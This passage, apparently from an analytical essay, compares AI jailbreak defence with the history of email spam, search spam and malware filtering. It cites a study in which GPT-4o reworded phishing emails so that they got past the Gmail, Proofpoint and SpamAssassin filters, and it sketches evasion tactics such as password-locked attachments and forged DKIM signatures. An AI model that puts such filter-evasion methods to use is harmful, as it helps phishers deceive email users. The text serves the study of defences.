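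The lag also limits how long a defence has to last. If open-weight models catch up in six months, safeguards on a closed model deny attackers a given ability for at most about six months. An attack that took seven months to find would give them nothing they couldn't already get from an open-weight model. But each new closed model brings new abilities to protect, so the developer has to build the next defence almost at once.

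### Cheap variants for both sides

In *Next-Generation Phishing*, Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024) measured how language models help each side in the contest between phishers and email filters. They had GPT-4o reword phishing emails and ran the results through three widely used filters. In one version the model had only instructions, such as to avoid any sense of urgency, and in the other it also had three worked examples.

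| Filter and test set | Original emails missed | Missed after rewording | Missed after rewording with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail, 600 short emails | 11 | 41 | 117 |
| Proofpoint, same emails | 8 | 46 | 95 |
| SpamAssassin, same emails | 24 | 55 | 135 |
| Gmail, 400 longer fraud emails | 4 | 49 | 51 |

With the short emails, rewording raised Gmail's miss rate from about 2% to almost 20%. With the longer emails, the examples added almost nothing, so the choice of examples seems to have mattered as much as having them.

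The researchers then trained three simple classifiers on emails that GPT-4 and Llama 3 had reworded in the same way, and tested them on other reworded emails. Accuracy rose by 10 to 13 percentage points, recovering most of the loss, and the best classifier reached 94.4%. As in other tests of this sort, though, nobody rewrote the emails again to beat the retrained classifiers.

Outside the laboratory, easy rewriting seems to have changed less than these results suggest. Columbia Engineering reports that AI was writing over half of spam emails by 2025, but that attackers mostly used it to fix typos and grammar, not to change their strategies. Spam's share of all email still fell by 2.28 percentage points that year, according to Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025*. Defenders were using language models too. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* credits one with blocking 20% more spam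 than before and reviewing 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day.

### How email filters reached a stable level

Email has been through the longest contest of this kind, and its defenders have done better than the search engines. Jackson (2007) reported in *How our spam filter works* that Gmail was receiving more spam but letting less of it into inboxes. Somanchi (2015) reported in *The mail you want, not the spam you don’t* that spam made up less than 0.1% of the average Gmail inbox and that less than 0.05% of wanted mail went to the spam folder. Google says in *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025) that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of phishing and malware.

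Attackers haven't given up. By Kaspersky's count, spam fell from 82.2% of email in 2010 to 72.1% in 2012, and it still made up 45% in 2025. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* reports that Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. If one in 1,000 got through, about 10,000 would reach inboxes a minute, or 14 million a day, which is still very few per user.

These accuracy figures are Google's own, and they leave out spam that Google never recognises. This gap is smaller than in search because people can see the spam in their inboxes and report it. By the definitions used for jailbreaks, email filtering looks like stabilisation at a very low level if defenders' costs have also levelled off. The published figures don't show whether they have.

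Gmail's real-world record looks far better than its results in the test by Afane and colleagues, where it missed 2% of even the old, unaltered phishing emails. A likely reason is that the test emails weren't part of a mass campaign. Conversable Economist's *Email Spam Declines?* (2013) describes another experiment, in which a group tried to send 345 million spam emails. A blacklist stopped three-quarters of them because of the server they came from, regardless of their wording, and only the remaining 82 million reached filters that examined the messages themselves.

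Digital signatures are another defence that doesn't depend on wording. Under a system called DKIM, the sending domain signs each message with a secret key, so a spammer can't easily pretend to be a bank. When email providers began to insist on signatures, spammers forged them by exploiting the short, 512-bit keys that many companies used. After a magazine article exposed the weakness in 2012, Google, Yahoo and Microsoft switched to longer keys, and Kaspersky reported that this had made forgery impossible with the computers of the time. Improving a filter that looks for particular words rarely defeats spammers in this way.

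Other things happened at the same time, so it's hard to say how much each contributed. Infosecurity Magazine's *US dropped as spam source in 2010, says Kaspersky* links that year's fall in spam to the closure of several botnets, networks of hijacked computers used to send spam. But spam still made up over 80% of email in 2011, and the much larger fall came in 2012. Kaspersky attributed that fall mainly to better filtering, and also to cheap legal advertising, which gave some spammers a better way to reach customers. Sellers of fake luxury goods were moving to social networks.

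Spammers have since found ways to send mail from addresses that filters trust. In 2025 they used Google Forms and OpenAI's team invitations to deliver their messages, so the mail came from the companies' real servers. Signatures can't stop this, because the sender is genuine. In search, spammers similarly place their pages on trusted sites to benefit from those sites' rank.

### Malware and attackers who need one success

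Malware is closer to jailbreaks in severity, since one infected computer can be enough to break into a company. Attackers also rewrite it constantly. Silicon UK reported in 2010 that, according to Symantec, the number of malware strains had risen more than a hundredfold in a year, and Google reports that 63% of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next. Google says Gmail's scanner still stops more than 99.9% of threats while processing over 300 billion attachments a week.

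Attackers have kept going despite low success rates. Kaspersky (2026) counted over 144 million malicious or unwanted attachments in 2025, 15% more than the year before, though the count covers only what its products blocked and so can't show whether more got through. Much of the change has been in method. Some attackers now lock the malicious file with a password and include the password in the message, so the recipient can open a file that an automatic scanner may not be able to read. Cloaking exploits the same gap between what an automatic system can see and what a person can see. Other attackers attach nothing harmful and persuade people to type the harmful command themselves.

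### Whether search is the unusual case

As in search, attackers in email and malware are still active after decades, and they change methods when an old one stops working. But search seems unusual in how much spam gets through in its worst areas. Hacked sites made up nearly 60% of results for some drug searches in 2012, while spam made up less than one in a thousand of the messages Gmail users were seeing by 2015.

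One reason may be that search spammers faced less pressure. The hacked network that Wang and colleagues studied was stable and rarely lost sites, unlike the botnets that sent email spam. Its software could generate backup web addresses if someone shut down its main server. The researchers checked those addresses up to a year ahead and found that none were registered, presumably because the operator had never needed one.

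A search engine also has to fill its results page, so if nearly every page about a drug is spam, some spam will rank near the top. An inbox can stay empty, and a chat model can refuse to answer. Jailbreak defence is more like email filtering in this respect, so spammers' much lower success rate in email is the better guide to how often jailbreaks will work.

People who receive spam are usually annoyed by it and may report it, which gives email filters such as Gmail's a steady supply of corrections. Chat developers lack this advantage because the person who receives a jailbroken answer is the attacker, who has little reason to report it. Developers have to pay for reports through bounties or find the attacks themselves, so they will probably learn about new methods more slowly than Gmail does.

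### The case against the comparison, and a reply

Even if this account of spam is right, spam may be the wrong model for jailbreaks. A click on a drug advertisement was worth roughly as much to a spammer one year as the next, while a jailbreak becomes more valuable whenever a model gains new abilities. Spam levels could also settle because everyone tolerated what got through. The spam record consists of averages over twenty years and billions of harmless nuisances, whereas the risk from jailbreaks comes from a few people who each need to succeed only once, with a tool that improves every few months.

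The best reply is that the comparison is about how attackers and detectors affect each other, which doesn't depend much on the value of a successful attack. Filters that relied on wording kept becoming less effective in search and email, and both sides' tests of language models suggest the same pattern. Defences lasted longer when they relied on something attackers needed and couldn't easily replace, such as a bank account or a trusted sender's key. This was also true of malware, where a single success is valuable. On this view, severity determines how low the success rate has to be, but not which defences are likely to achieve that rate.

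That seems right about methods, but it only partly answers the point about growing abilities. If the harm from each successful jailbreak doubled every year, developers would have to halve the number of successes every year to keep total harm constant. Spam filters never had to do that, so their record can't show whether it is possible.
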